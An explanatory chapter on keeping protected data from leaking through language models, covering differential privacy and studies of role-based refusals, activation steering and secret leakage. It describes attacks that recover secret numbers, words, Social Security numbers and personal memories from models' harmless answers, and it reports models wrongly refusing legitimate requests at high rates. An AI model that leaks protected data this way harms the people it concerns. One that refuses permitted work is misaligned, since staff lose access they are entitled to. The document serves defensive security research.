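Under differential privacy, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with one version of a record as with the other. If ε is 0, the probabilities must be equal, which is noninterference. If ε is 0.1, they can differ by up to about 10%, and if ε is 1, by a factor of up to about 2.7. A looser version lets the limit fail with a small probability, called δ.

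Suppose a user knows every patient's diagnosis except Mrs Lindqvist's, and thinks there is a 1% chance that she has epilepsy. An exact count of patients with epilepsy would reveal whether she has it. A noisy count with an ε of 1 would justify raising the user's estimate to at most 2.7%. Cell suppression and auditing offer no comparable protection against someone who knows this much.

The simplest way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism. The hospital first works out the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that changing one record could change the true answer. For a count, Δ is 1. It then adds random noise x drawn from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

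(1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), with b = Δ/ε.

Suppose D has 212 epilepsy patients and D′ has 211. Any published number's distances from 212 and 211 differ by at most 1, so its densities under D and D′ differ by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which is e^ε. When ε is 0.1, b is 10, and the published count falls within 30 of the true one about 95% of the time; when ε is 1, it falls within 3 equally often.

The same noise can stop the tracker attack that revealed one patient's drinking by subtracting a total of 310 units of alcohol a week from a total of 352. If the hospital caps each patient's entry at 100 units, Δ is 100, and with an ε of 1 each total gets noise with a standard deviation of about 141. The difference between the totals then has noise with a standard deviation of 200, which hides the man's 42 units. The noise also makes both totals nearly useless because they cover only about 40 patients,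 but it would hardly matter in a total for 40,000.

### How epsilon adds up

Epsilons add up over queries, even if the user chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Two answers with ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy differential privacy with ε₁ + ε₂. A hundred answers at 0.1 each add up to 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. This accounts for the averaging attack too, since every repetition with fresh noise adds to the total. With a small delta, researchers can prove the slower, square-root growth that Burnat used for colluding accounts.

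A hospital can set a limit on total privacy loss in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop answering questions once it is used up. Some sets of questions use less of the budget than others. If the hospital publishes a count of epilepsy patients for each of ten wards, and each patient is in only one ward, changing one patient's diagnosis affects only one count. Publishing all ten counts therefore uses the same amount of the budget as publishing one.

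People can use the noisy answers however they like without weakening the guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the data. A language model that sees only noisy counts could report on them, compare them or answer any number of questions about them, and users still couldn't learn more about any patient's record than the counts allow.

The definition compares databases that differ in one record. If they differ in k records, the limit becomes kε. For a family of five with the same inherited disease, an ε of 0.1 per record becomes 0.5, which is still a useful limit. But if the hospital stores each visit as a separate record, a patient with 20 visits and an ε of 1 per record has a combined ε of 20, which allows the probability of a result to differ by a factor of nearly 500 million. The hospital should therefore define a record as everything it holds about one patient. Grouping data this way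 is harder for a secret project mentioned in 1,000 documents, because somebody first has to find them all.

Differential privacy also protects only what depends on individual records. It would let an intelligence agency publish an almost exact count of its staff, even if the size of the agency is the secret. It works much better for counts than for prose. Xin and colleagues used it to train a model that wrote synthetic medical notes, and the notes were less useful for answering exam questions than no notes.

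### Less noise for trusted users

An organisation may want to give some users more accurate statistics than others. Suppose the hospital gives its own analysts counts with noise of standard deviation 3, and outside researchers the same counts with noise of standard deviation 5. If the software draws the noise independently for each person, the outsiders can reduce it by averaging their answers. The average of 100 answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, so together the outsiders know the count much more accurately than the analysts do.

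Researchers who study this problem, which they call multilevel trust, solve it by making the noise correlated. The software draws one noise value with a standard deviation of 3, adds it to the true count and gives the result to every analyst. It then adds further independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the analysts' number and gives that result to every outsider. The variances of independent noise add, and 3² + 4² = 5², so the outsiders' number has the intended standard deviation of 5.

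A hundred outsiders who compare answers now all have the same number. If an analyst joins them, the group learns nothing beyond what the analyst already knew, because the software computed the outsiders' number from the analyst's number without using the data again. In terms of differential privacy, the group's ε is that of its most trusted member rather than the sum of every member's ε. The hospital can also promote an outsider to analyst and give them the more accurate number without increasing the patients' privacy loss beyond the analysts' ε.

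The Laplace mechanism allows the same construction. To raise the noise from scale b₁ to a larger scale b₂, the software leaves the noisy number unchanged with probability (b₁/b₂)² and otherwise adds fresh Laplace noise of scale b₂. With an ε of 1 for analysts and 0.1 for outsiders, the scales for a count are 1 and 10. Outsiders then get the analysts' number unaltered 1% of the time, but they can't tell when.

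This protection against pooling applies only to users who ask the same question. If one outsider asks for all epilepsy patients and another asks for all except Mrs Lindqvist, the two answers have separate noise and their epsilons add up, just as if one person had asked both. The hospital would then have to count everybody's questions against one privacy budget, which has the same drawback as a shared audit log. It can avoid this by choosing a fixed set of tables in advance and publishing one version for each level of trust.

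## Models told or trained to refuse by role

Noisy counts suit the hospital's researcher, but the receptionist and the doctor ask about individual patients and need answers in words. Many designs for such users rely on the model to refuse requests that exceed the user's access. Developers tell the model who is asking, or train it on examples of what each role may see. The protected data usually remains in the model's weights or context, so the model can disclose it if it fails to refuse.

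### A rule in the prompt

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and puts the access rules in its context. When a receptionist logs in, the software adds a few lines that state what this user may see and tell the model to refuse anything else. Because the role comes from the login, a user who types "I am a doctor" should gain no extra access, but this works only if the model gives the software's text priority over the user's.

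In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such refusals are for database permissions, where a program can determine the right decision exactly. They used Spider and BIRD, two collections of English questions with matching SQL queries, and defined four roles for each of 233 databases. One role could read everything, another only certain tables, a third only certain columns, and the last very little. The model had to refuse whenever the query needed a table or column that the role could not read.

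They compared three designs:

- **Prompting.** One model receives the question, the structure of the database and the user's permissions. It writes either the SQL or "Access Denied".
- **Two-step check.** A model writes the SQL without seeing the permissions. A separate call to a model then lists the tables and columns in that SQL, compares them with the permissions, and allows or denies the query.
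- **Fine-tuning.** Further training on examples, about half of them forbidden, adjusts a small set of extra weights (an adapter) so that the model writes SQL for permitted requests and refuses the others.

The table shows both kinds of error. "Wrong refusals" is the share of a system's refusals that it should not have made.

| System | Spider: forbidden requests allowed | Spider: wrong refusals | BIRD: forbidden requests allowed | BIRD: wrong refusals |
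|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 29% | 9% | 24% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini, two-step | 14% | 11% | 5% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 42% | 7% | 17% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-step | 12% | 13% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 8% | 16% | 25% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 44% | 36% | 39% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B, two-step | 16% | 9% | 13% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 7% | 6% | 19% | 44% |

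With the separate check, these three models let through far fewer forbidden requests. A fourth, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, let through more on Spider, rising from 8% to 13%, although its wrong refusals fell from 24% to 10%. The check also let the first model focus on the SQL, which may be why GPT-4o-mini's queries for permitted Spider requests were correct 68% of the time, up from 42%.

GPT-4o-mini did the checking in every two-step row, so Llama and Mistral improved partly because a more capable model made the decision. When Mistral checked its own SQL on Spider, it caught 96% of the forbidden requests, but half of its refusals were wrong. If half the requests were forbidden, as in the training data, it also refused about 94% of the legitimate ones, so it barely distinguished between the two.

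Most errors came from requests that mixed permitted and forbidden data. In one example, a user could read employees' names and departments but not their salaries, and asked for the average salary in each department. The prompted model wrote the query, while the two-step check detected the salary column and denied the request.

Longer policies also made refusals less reliable. Klisura and colleagues grouped the BIRD policies by length, with group averages ranging from 2,700 to 22,700 characters. The share of the two-step system's refusals that were wrong rose from 14% with the shortest policies to 47% with the longest. They also report that the system wrongly allowed 33% of requests under the longest policies, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that it refused 97% of forbidden requests.

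A correctly configured database enforces these permissions itself, whatever SQL the model writes. A model that knows the permissions can still save time by skipping queries that the database would reject. In a simulation with 2,000 requests, checking permissions first cut an agent's calls to the model from 5,168 to 2,734 and its average response time from 4.4 seconds to 0.5.

### Several rules at once

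Real permissions often depend on several conditions. A nurse might be allowed to read a ward's patient records only during a shift and only from a hospital computer. A 2025 benchmark called OrgAccess tests such combinations. Each case gives the model a user's role, one or more permissions and a request, and the model must choose between full access, partial access and rejection.

According to Klisura and colleagues, even GPT-4.1 struggled when several rules interacted. They ran the benchmark on the weaker GPT-4o-mini and scored each of the three decisions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses cases or raises false alarms. The model averaged 0.29 on the easiest cases and 0.20 on the hardest. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three decisions were equally common. A two-step check raised the averages to 0.38 and 0.25.

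The prompted model erred heavily towards refusal. On the medium and hard cases, its F1 for full access was zero, so it recognised practically none of the requests it should have granted in full. A hospital that measured only disclosures would miss this problem, though its nurses would notice when the model refused their legitimate requests.

### Training on examples of who may ask what

The fine-tuned models in the table were trained only on Spider. Mistral did well on new Spider requests, allowing 7% of the forbidden ones. On BIRD, which has larger databases and longer policies, it allowed 19%, and its wrong refusals rose from 6% to 44%.

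Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, tested training on broader office requests. They drew up two organisation charts with 20 roles each, one in which a chief executive supervised everybody directly and one with four managers between the chief executive and the staff. Each training example combined a role, a request and the right decision. Managers inherited the permissions of the people below them, so the models had to learn the hierarchy as well as the topics.

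Some models learned only to grant or deny access, and others learned to write the answer or a refusal. The table gives results on requests adapted from an existing collection. ModernBERT is a small model for classifying text.

| Model | Forbidden requests granted | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT Large, decision only | 19% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, decision only | 20% | 6% |
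| Llama 3.2 3B, writes the answer | 27% | 17% |

Llama made more of both errors when it had to answer as well as decide, which supports separating the two tasks. Larger models did not do better. Llama 3.1 8B granted 29% of forbidden requests when it only had to decide. But the test may be unfairly hard. Software grouped the requests by similarity and assigned the groups to roles, so there was no written policy. A sensible person might also have failed to guess who could ask what.

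### Marking each question with the user's status

A model may identify a user's role more reliably if the question itself contains a signal of that role. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to unlock restricted knowledge for users with an assigned key. The similarly named *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) hides the signal in the wording of the question. It distinguishes experts, who may get medical or legal answers, from laypeople, who may not.

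After a user logs in, a small language model rewords the question. It can always use the 500 most common words. The designers randomly split the rest of its vocabulary into two halves, one for experts and one for laypeople. When the small model rewords an expert's question, the software subtracts 10 from the score of every word in the laypeople's half, which makes those words about 22,000 (e^10) times less likely relative to the others. For example, the expert's version of one physics question used "essential" where the layperson's version used "necessary".

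The main model then learns from 12,000 reworded questions. It learns to answer the experts' versions and refuse the laypeople's, except on harmless topics, where it answers both. A layperson cannot gain access by copying an expert's vocabulary, because the software rewords every question again according to the user's login.

Saha and colleagues compared this with instructions in the prompt and with ordinary fine-tuning, which used the original wording. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

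| Questions and error | Prompt only | Ordinary fine-tuning | sudoLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' questions: laypeople got an answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Patients' questions: experts got a refusal | 21% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Medical exam: laypeople got an answer | 30% | 99% | 0% |
| Medical exam: experts got a refusal | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Legal tasks: laypeople got an answer | 53% | 63% | 0% |
| Legal tasks: experts got a refusal | 0% | 0% | 15% |

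Ordinary fine-tuning appeared to work perfectly on the patients' questions, which came from the same source as some of the training data. However, the fine-tuned model answered 99% of the forbidden exam questions, which were also medical but written in a different style. An organisation that tested it only on questions like its training data would have missed this failure.

sudoLLM handled the change of style much better and made its mistakes mostly by refusing experts. The result depended on the model, however. With GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, sudoLLM still answered 36% of laypeople's exam questions. The design also distinguishes only two groups of users, far fewer than a hospital has.

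### Writing out the permission check

*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write out a permission check before it answers. The software puts the user's permission labels in the system prompt, which the user cannot edit, and attaches labels to every retrieved document and tool. The model writes down which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has and whether they match, then answers or refuses. In the hospital, it might write that the question concerns psychiatry but the user has permission only for cardiology, and then refuse.

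The training examples cover users with the right permission, the wrong permission or no permission. Li and colleagues tested three small models on five datasets, which covered knowledge in the weights, retrieved documents and tools. The number of different labels ranged from three to 1,234. The trained models refused nearly 100% of unauthorised requests but lost some accuracy on authorised ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.3 to 6.6 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and Mistral 7B lost about ten points on a test of general knowledge.

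They also tested a version of SudoLM on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. It blocked most requests from users with no permission, but users with permission for the wrong subject got through 79% to 100% of the time. With Chain-of-Authorization, those users got through at most 0.14% of the time, or one question in about 730. Chain-of-Authorization's weakest result was with the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, which let through 6.5% of requests from users with no permission. Even a perfect score on 732 questions would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence.

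The written check influences the result. Inserting a false statement into the check for an authorised request, such as that the permissions did not match, raised the refusal rate from 0% to 100%. An error in the opposite direction would presumably lead the model to answer a request it should refuse. For example, if the model classifies a question about a patient's lithium dose as general pharmacology instead of psychiatry, it can complete the rest of the check correctly and still disclose psychiatric treatment.

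A line or two of ordinary code can compare existing labels without misreading them. The training is more useful for knowledge in the model's weights, which has no labels, so the model has to recognise what a question is about.

### Steering the model's activations

Two further methods change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, without changing its weights. At each layer, the activations for a word form a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. The same question produces different points when the prompt specifies different permissions.

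Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use these differences in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a method they call AAAC. They run sample questions for each department through the model and average the activations at a few middle layers. The average for a department is its anchor. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software changes the activations h to

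h + α(c − h) − β Σ(cⱼ − h),

where c is the anchor for the user's own department and the sum covers the anchors cⱼ of the departments that the user may not consult. The term with α pulls the activations towards the permitted anchor, and the term with β pushes them away from the others.

In one dimension, suppose h is 5, the user's anchor is at 0 and a single forbidden anchor is at 8. With the published settings of α = 0.6 and β = 0.02, the new value is 5 − 3 − 0.06 = 1.94. The model continues from this value and, if the method works, writes an answer suited to the user's department.

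Zhang and colleagues tested AAAC on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using synthetic questions about a company with five departments. The violation score reflects how often restricted terms appeared in the answers.

| | No permission rule | Rule in the prompt | AAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation score | 2.5–4.7% | 1.8–3.3% | 0.5–0.9% |
| Success rate of attacks | 89–92% | 28–31% | 8–10% |

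The violation score is low even for models with no rule, so it leaves little room for improvement. It may also miss some disclosures, because an answer could reveal that the company plans to dismiss staff without using any term on the human resources department's list. The difference in the attack tests is more impressive. AAAC made answers 10% to 25% slower, and for one model, Gemma, it reduced how well answers served the user's legitimate purpose from 81% to 75%.

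A related method learns the adjustment from examples. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first compared activations with and without a permission in the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions at each layer, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation that permissions caused. PERMIT learns a small set of such directions and, for each permission, a separate adjustment that changes activations only along those directions. One version multiplies the activations along each direction by a number between 0 and 1, which reduces some and leaves others nearly unchanged.

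The test for PERMIT used about 16,000 documents from a medical management system, with roles for medical, financial, logistics and personnel staff. Each role had four permission levels, which determined the fields a user could see. The protected text was in the model's context, and the model had to use only the part the user was permitted to see. Sun and colleagues report that between 0% and 2.5% of answers disclosed something beyond the user's permission.

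Both methods need access to the model's internal computation, and companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide this. A hospital could use the methods only with a model it runs itself, or with its supplier's help.

### Why let the model decide?

An exact permission check needs a label on each item, but much of an organisation's knowledge is unlabelled. A model trained on the hospital's clinical notes has no labels in its weights, but it can still infer that a question about lithium probably concerns psychiatry.

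A model can also make distinctions that would be awkward to write as rules about documents or columns. A receptionist may need to know that a patient will arrive in a wheelchair, but not why. If a doctor's note gives both facts in one sentence, a system that can only release or withhold the whole note must either reveal the reason or leave the receptionist unprepared. A model could mention the wheelchair and omit the reason.

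These methods are also often easy to change. An administrator can edit a prompt in minutes, and AAAC needs only some labelled sample questions to add a department. sudoLLM needs training, but Saha and colleagues spent only about $1,700 on commercial models for the whole study. *LLMAC* (2026) argues that one language model could combine role-based rules, attribute-based rules and permissions set by a document's owner, and explain each decision. An explanation would at least help a nurse whose request the model had wrongly refused.

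Saha and colleagues describe sudoLLM as an additional layer of security, and Klisura and colleagues conclude that sensitive data still needs independent checks alongside their method.

### What the scores leave out

The models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The most capable one in the main tests was GPT-4o, from 2024, and the 2026 papers on activation steering and Chain-of-Authorization used models with at most 8 billion weights. A current frontier model would probably follow a long policy much more accurately. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's leaks in the small test of AI agents described earlier suggest that newer models still don't apply every rule reliably.

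A better model would fail less often, but testing still couldn't guarantee that it would refuse every request it should, because test sets contain only ordinary requests and known attacks. Saha and colleagues review research showing that determined users still get past the refusals of trained models.

Most of the tests also count a refusal as a success without measuring what the user could infer from it. Some refusals disclose protected data outright. Klisura and colleagues found that Mistral sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then continued with the forbidden query.

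All these studies score answers one at a time, so they also miss secrets that users could infer by combining several permitted answers. A model with a perfect score on Spider and BIRD could still reveal the flight's secret destination by telling the ground crew both its cargo and its fuel. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AAAC does not track information that accumulates over a conversation.

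## What a model reveals while it refuses

A model that refuses every forbidden request can still leak protected data through its answers to permitted ones. If a hospital puts Mrs Lindqvist's diagnosis in its assistant's context with an instruction to keep it private, the model processes that diagnosis before writing any answer, even directions to the car park. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested whether such a secret affects harmless answers enough for someone to infer it.

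Researchers gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them not to reveal, hint at or encode it. They then asked each model for the number directly, using five increasingly blunt requests for each of four secrets. The models refused all 160 requests, so all eight would have earned a perfect score on a test that counts refusals.

The researchers then gave the models harmless tasks, such as listing 20 random numbers, writing a recipe or inventing the statistics of a basketball game. For each model they trained a decoder, a small language model that guesses the secret from the answers. An attacker can train a decoder without anyone's private data by putting a thousand invented secrets into the public model's context, one at a time, and recording what it writes.

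The decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, they recovered the whole number 82% of the time from Opus and 44% from Gemini, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts. For eight-digit secrets, they got 41% of the individual digits right for Gemini, against 10% by chance. These are the best results across many combinations of task and decoder, so an attacker who picked one combination at random would usually do worse.

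### The number that never comes up

Fairoze and colleagues propose a cause they call suppression, in which a model told to protect the number 47, for example, avoids writing it even in a list of random numbers, where it would mean nothing.

Suppose a model picks numbers evenly from 00 to 99 but always skips its secret. An attacker learns little from one list of 20, because any given number is missing from about 82% of such lists. After 1,000 numbers, the chance that a particular harmless number is still missing is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the one number that has never appeared is almost certainly the secret. Real models don't pick evenly, which can make the secret easier to find. If a model includes 47 in nearly every list it writes, a single list without it is strong evidence that 47 is the secret.

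To test the idea, the researchers put other numbers of the same length in the context alongside the secret. For four of the six models, the decoders recovered the protected number far more often than chance, but they never did better than chance on the unprotected ones. The instruction to protect a number seems to have made it recoverable. Recovery was much lower here, though. With four digits, it ranged from 0.3% to 2.3% for Opus and Gemini, well above the 0.01% expected by chance but far below 82%.

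Models that avoided their secret more also tended to leak more. This correlation comes mainly from the difference between models that leak and models that hardly leak at all. Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 even though it avoided its secret slightly less, so suppression probably doesn't fully explain the leaks.

If suppression is the cause, a more forceful instruction could make the model reveal more. Fairoze and colleagues tried five wordings of the instruction with two-digit secrets. The table shows how often the decoder got a digit right, where chance is 10%.

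| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal confidentiality policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Strict rule, with the secret at the end | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| Standard instruction | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| One short line | 5% | 17% | 69% |
| Note in a file of personal details | 4% | 8% | 66% |

An administrator who responded to a leak with a sterner policy would have made Opus and GPT-5.4 leak more. Gemini avoided its secret almost completely under every wording, so the wording made little difference. The decoders were trained only on answers given under the standard instruction, which may explain part of the drop in the last two rows but can't explain why the long policy scored higher than that instruction. The scores also come from only ten secrets, none of which the decoders had seen in training.

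Training a model to follow instructions may increase the leakage too. OLMo 3 is an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage of its training. A decoder's uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 6.64 bits to 2.91 when it used the first version's answers, and to 1.37 when it used the final version's.

### Where the attack stops working

Some models leaked more than others. For two of the eight, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the decoders did no better than chance on secrets of four or more digits, though both models leaked some information about shorter ones.

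The amount leaked also depends on the task. Requests for lists and grids of numbers leaked the most, while creative writing and conversation leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. The attacker must know the secret's length and which model the organisation uses, and the instruction must single out one value to protect. The attacker must also pay to train a decoder for that model. For Opus, the queries would cost about $134 for two-digit secrets and about $5,000 for the best attack on four-digit ones. The attacker pays this only once, because the same decoder works against everyone who uses the model.

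A further experiment makes the results on open-ended tasks less reassuring. The researchers took 178 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot and had six models answer them with a single secret digit in the context. They then deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder that compared the meaning of the remaining text still identified Opus's secret digit 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. A decoder that used only the answer's length identified GPT-5.4's 41% of the time. The test had only 80 cases, and a single digit is a very small secret, but suppressing a number in a list can't explain either result.

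The study also included a hostile user who tried to make the model leak. This user recovered complete nine-digit US Social Security numbers in 74% of trials with Opus and 41% with Gemini.

### Stories that avoid a word

Secret words affect prose in a similar way. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave each of seven models a secret word and asked it for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so guessing would be right half the time. In one condition, the researchers told the model not to mention or hint at the word, and in the other, they told it to avoid every theme and image associated with the word.

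| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid anything related |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

No story contained its secret word, but a model whose secret word was "violin" described a slender stringed instrument and a bow, and one whose word was "lighthouse" wrote about an old man polishing a great lens.

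The right-hand column still shows a leak, because it falls far below 50%. A reader who is wrong 91% of the time can choose the other story and be right 91% of the time. The models had steered their stories away from the secret. When told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. Sonnet set about two thirds of its 15 stories in a lighthouse under this instruction, but when "lighthouse" was the secret, it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

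The stronger instruction did make the exact word harder to name. Across the seven models, a reader with up to 20 guesses named it in 45 of 210 stories under the milder instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. An organisation that worries only about readers working out the secret from the text would be better served by the stronger instruction. But an attacker who already suspects one of two diagnoses only needs to tell them apart, and the avoidance helps with that nearly as much as the hint does.

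Short jokes leaked nothing. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and an answer that doesn't depend on the secret word can't reveal it.

### Memories behind a routine email

Numbers and single words are artificial secrets, so Fairoze and colleagues also tested the kind of personal memories that assistants store about users. They put a random selection from one user's profile into Opus's context and gave the model everyday tasks, such as writing to a performance review committee. They then used a trained classifier to predict from the finished text whether a particular memory had been in the context. This test resembles the comparison between two hospitals that differ in one diagnosis.

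The classifier flagged 64% of the memories that were present and 32% of those that were absent. A flag therefore doubles the odds that the assistant holds a memory, which would raise an attacker's estimate from, for example, 10% to about 18%. At a stricter threshold, with a 2.4% false-alarm rate, the classifier found 14% of the memories present, while a language model that looked for explicit mentions found 8%.

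In one email, the classifier correctly detected a memory about reading two books on adoption, though the email never mentioned this. One correct guess could be luck, and some of the classifier's advantage may come from detecting paraphrases that the other model missed. The test covered only one profile and one model, but it suggests that checking an answer for protected facts will miss some of what the answer reveals.

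### A safe refusal and an unsafe list

An organisation can prevent the decision to refuse from revealing anything confidential. Suppose the hospital's assistant refuses every question from a receptionist about a diagnosis, regardless of the patient or what the record contains. The decision depends only on the question and the role, so it is simulatable and reveals nothing about the record. If ordinary software prints the same refusal each time, the wording reveals nothing either.

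But the receptionist also asks about parking, appointment letters and taxis. When the diagnosis is in the context, the model bases those answers on text that includes it. Noninterference requires that the diagnosis not change the probability of any of them.

Refusal training aims to stop the model from stating the secret, and that goal can conflict with noninterference. If a model never writes its secret number, the probability that it writes a list containing 47 is zero when the secret is 47. Noninterference then requires that probability to be zero for every other secret too. The same reasoning applies to every two-digit number, so the model could never write one for anyone. To write two-digit numbers and still satisfy noninterference, it has to write 47 just as often when 47 is the secret as when it isn't. Differential privacy also rules out avoiding only the secret number, however large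 epsilon is, because no multiple of zero equals a positive probability.

In the hospital, this means that if a receptionist asks for five common reasons why patients can't drive, the list should include epilepsy equally often whether or not Mrs Lindqvist has it. A model that has learned to be careful with her diagnosis may leave epilepsy out if she has it.

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that when the possible secrets are few and known, developers could train a model to write the secret at its normal frequency. They see no clear way to do this for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the phrases whose frequency must stay the same.

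The definition allows a model to have a secret in its context and ignore it. GPT-5.4 nano may come close to ignoring secrets that are long numbers, but proving that a model ignores a secret is hard. A 1993 guide in *The Rainbow Books*, a collection of US government security manuals, describes how engineers prove noninterference for an ordinary system. They label each variable as visible or invisible to a given user. Then they show that invisible variables can't affect visible ones, that the system's output to the user depends only on visible variables, and that actions by more highly cleared users don't change the visible variables.

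A language model has no such division. Once it has read the diagnosis, the numbers it computes for each later word can depend on the diagnosis, and its answer comes from those numbers. If the diagnosis was in the training data instead, the weights themselves may differ between the two hospitals. We therefore can't use the usual proof, though this doesn't show that any particular answer leaks. We can only test the model, and no set of tests can cover every question, answer and pair of secrets.

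### What an assistant gives up by ignoring the secret

A model that did satisfy noninterference would be less useful, and a proof about Hangman shows why. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) considers a chatbot that is supposed to think of a word but has no private memory, so each reply depends only on the visible conversation. Suppose the pattern so far is a blank, A, a blank and E, which fits both "cake" and "game", and the player guesses K. The right reply is yes for "cake" and no for "game". Since the conversation is identical in both cases, the chatbot has the same probability of saying yes in each, and it can't be reliably right for both words.

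Such a chatbot can't leak its word, because the word has no effect on what it writes, but for the same reason it can't host the game. Similarly, an assistant whose answers to the receptionist never depend on the diagnosis can't use it to arrange suitable transport. If the receptionist needs to know that Mrs Lindqvist can't drive, someone at the hospital has to decide that receptionists may see this fact and record it where they can see it. The assistant can then use that record, rather than the diagnosis, to book the taxi.

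Much of the appeal of relying on refusals is that nobody has to make such decisions in advance. The model is supposed to use everything it has been given and disclose only what is appropriate. But an answer that uses the diagnosis depends on it, and noninterference forbids that dependence.

### How many questions an attacker needs

An organisation that can't reach zero leakage may want to know how long a small leak takes to become a disclosure. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure leakage as mutual information, I, the average number of bits by which one answer reduces the attacker's uncertainty. They state that an attacker who accepts a probability of error ε needs at least

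log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. For an error of 5%, log₂(1/0.05) is 4.32. The attacker then needs about 432 queries if each leaks 0.01 bits, and 9 if each leaks 0.5 bits. The argument is that N answers can't carry more than N × I bits in total, so the attacker must keep asking until the total is large enough. By this formula, doubling the leak per answer halves the number of questions.

These figures overstate how many queries an attacker needs to learn a yes/no secret, such as whether a patient has epilepsy. An evenly balanced yes/no secret holds only one bit, so no attacker needs 4.32. Suppose each answer independently points to the truth 89% of the time, which leaks 0.5 bits. An attacker who asks three times and goes with the majority is wrong only 3.4% of the time, so three queries are enough where the formula gives nine. The inequality behind the proof does give a valid minimum for this case.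 At 5% error the attacker needs 0.71 bits, which takes at least 72 queries at 0.01 bits each or two at 0.5.

Longer secrets take more queries. With K equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin's version of the bound is

((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I,

which for a four-digit code comes to about 1,160 queries at 0.01 bits each.

The inverse relationship held up well in experiments on seven models, in which the researchers tried to extract hidden instructions, get past safety training or recover knowledge that developers had tried to delete. For attacks that adapted to earlier answers, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the size of the leak. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's word probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw its written reasoning needed a few dozen. A hospital that shows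 users the assistant's reasoning, perhaps to make it seem more trustworthy, could therefore be letting attackers succeed with far fewer queries.

An average can also hide a serious leak. If an assistant states a four-digit code once in 1,000 answers and otherwise reveals nothing, the average leak is only about 0.013 bits per answer, yet one user in 1,000 gets the whole code on the first attempt. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) compares this kind of average with maximal leakage, which measures how much an answer can improve an attacker's chance of guessing correctly, and notes that the average can be arbitrarily many times smaller. In this example, the chance of guessing the code after one answer rises elevenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900, so maximal leakage is about 3.5 bits, some 260 times the average.

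### When a small leak is acceptable

An administrator might reply that 0.01 bits is too little to worry about. Designers of secure computers have long accepted some leakage through covert channels, which are unintended routes for information to leave a system. The guide in *The Rainbow Books* cites a US standard under which designers could ignore channels slower than 0.1 bits a second and should slow the rest to 1 bit a second where possible. But the guide says that no specific policy justifies those numbers and that the right limit depends on what the system protects.

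The guide describes a system that processes 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel that leaks 10,000 bits a second would release 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, which the guide considers a negligible threat. A second system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel that leaks at the "ignorable" rate of 0.1 bits a second would release one of these keys in under 11 minutes.

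Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed that a channel can be unsafe even if its long-run transmission rate is zero. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, but the first four bits arrive intact after 15 units. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion", which also covers how long the secret is and how accurately it arrives.

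A yes/no diagnosis is the shortest possible secret, so a hospital is much more like the system with the keys than the one with the images. The administrator's reply is stronger when the secret is a long report whose value lies in its details, or when it expires tomorrow. The reply is also reasonable when a right guess would do as little harm as a wrong one.

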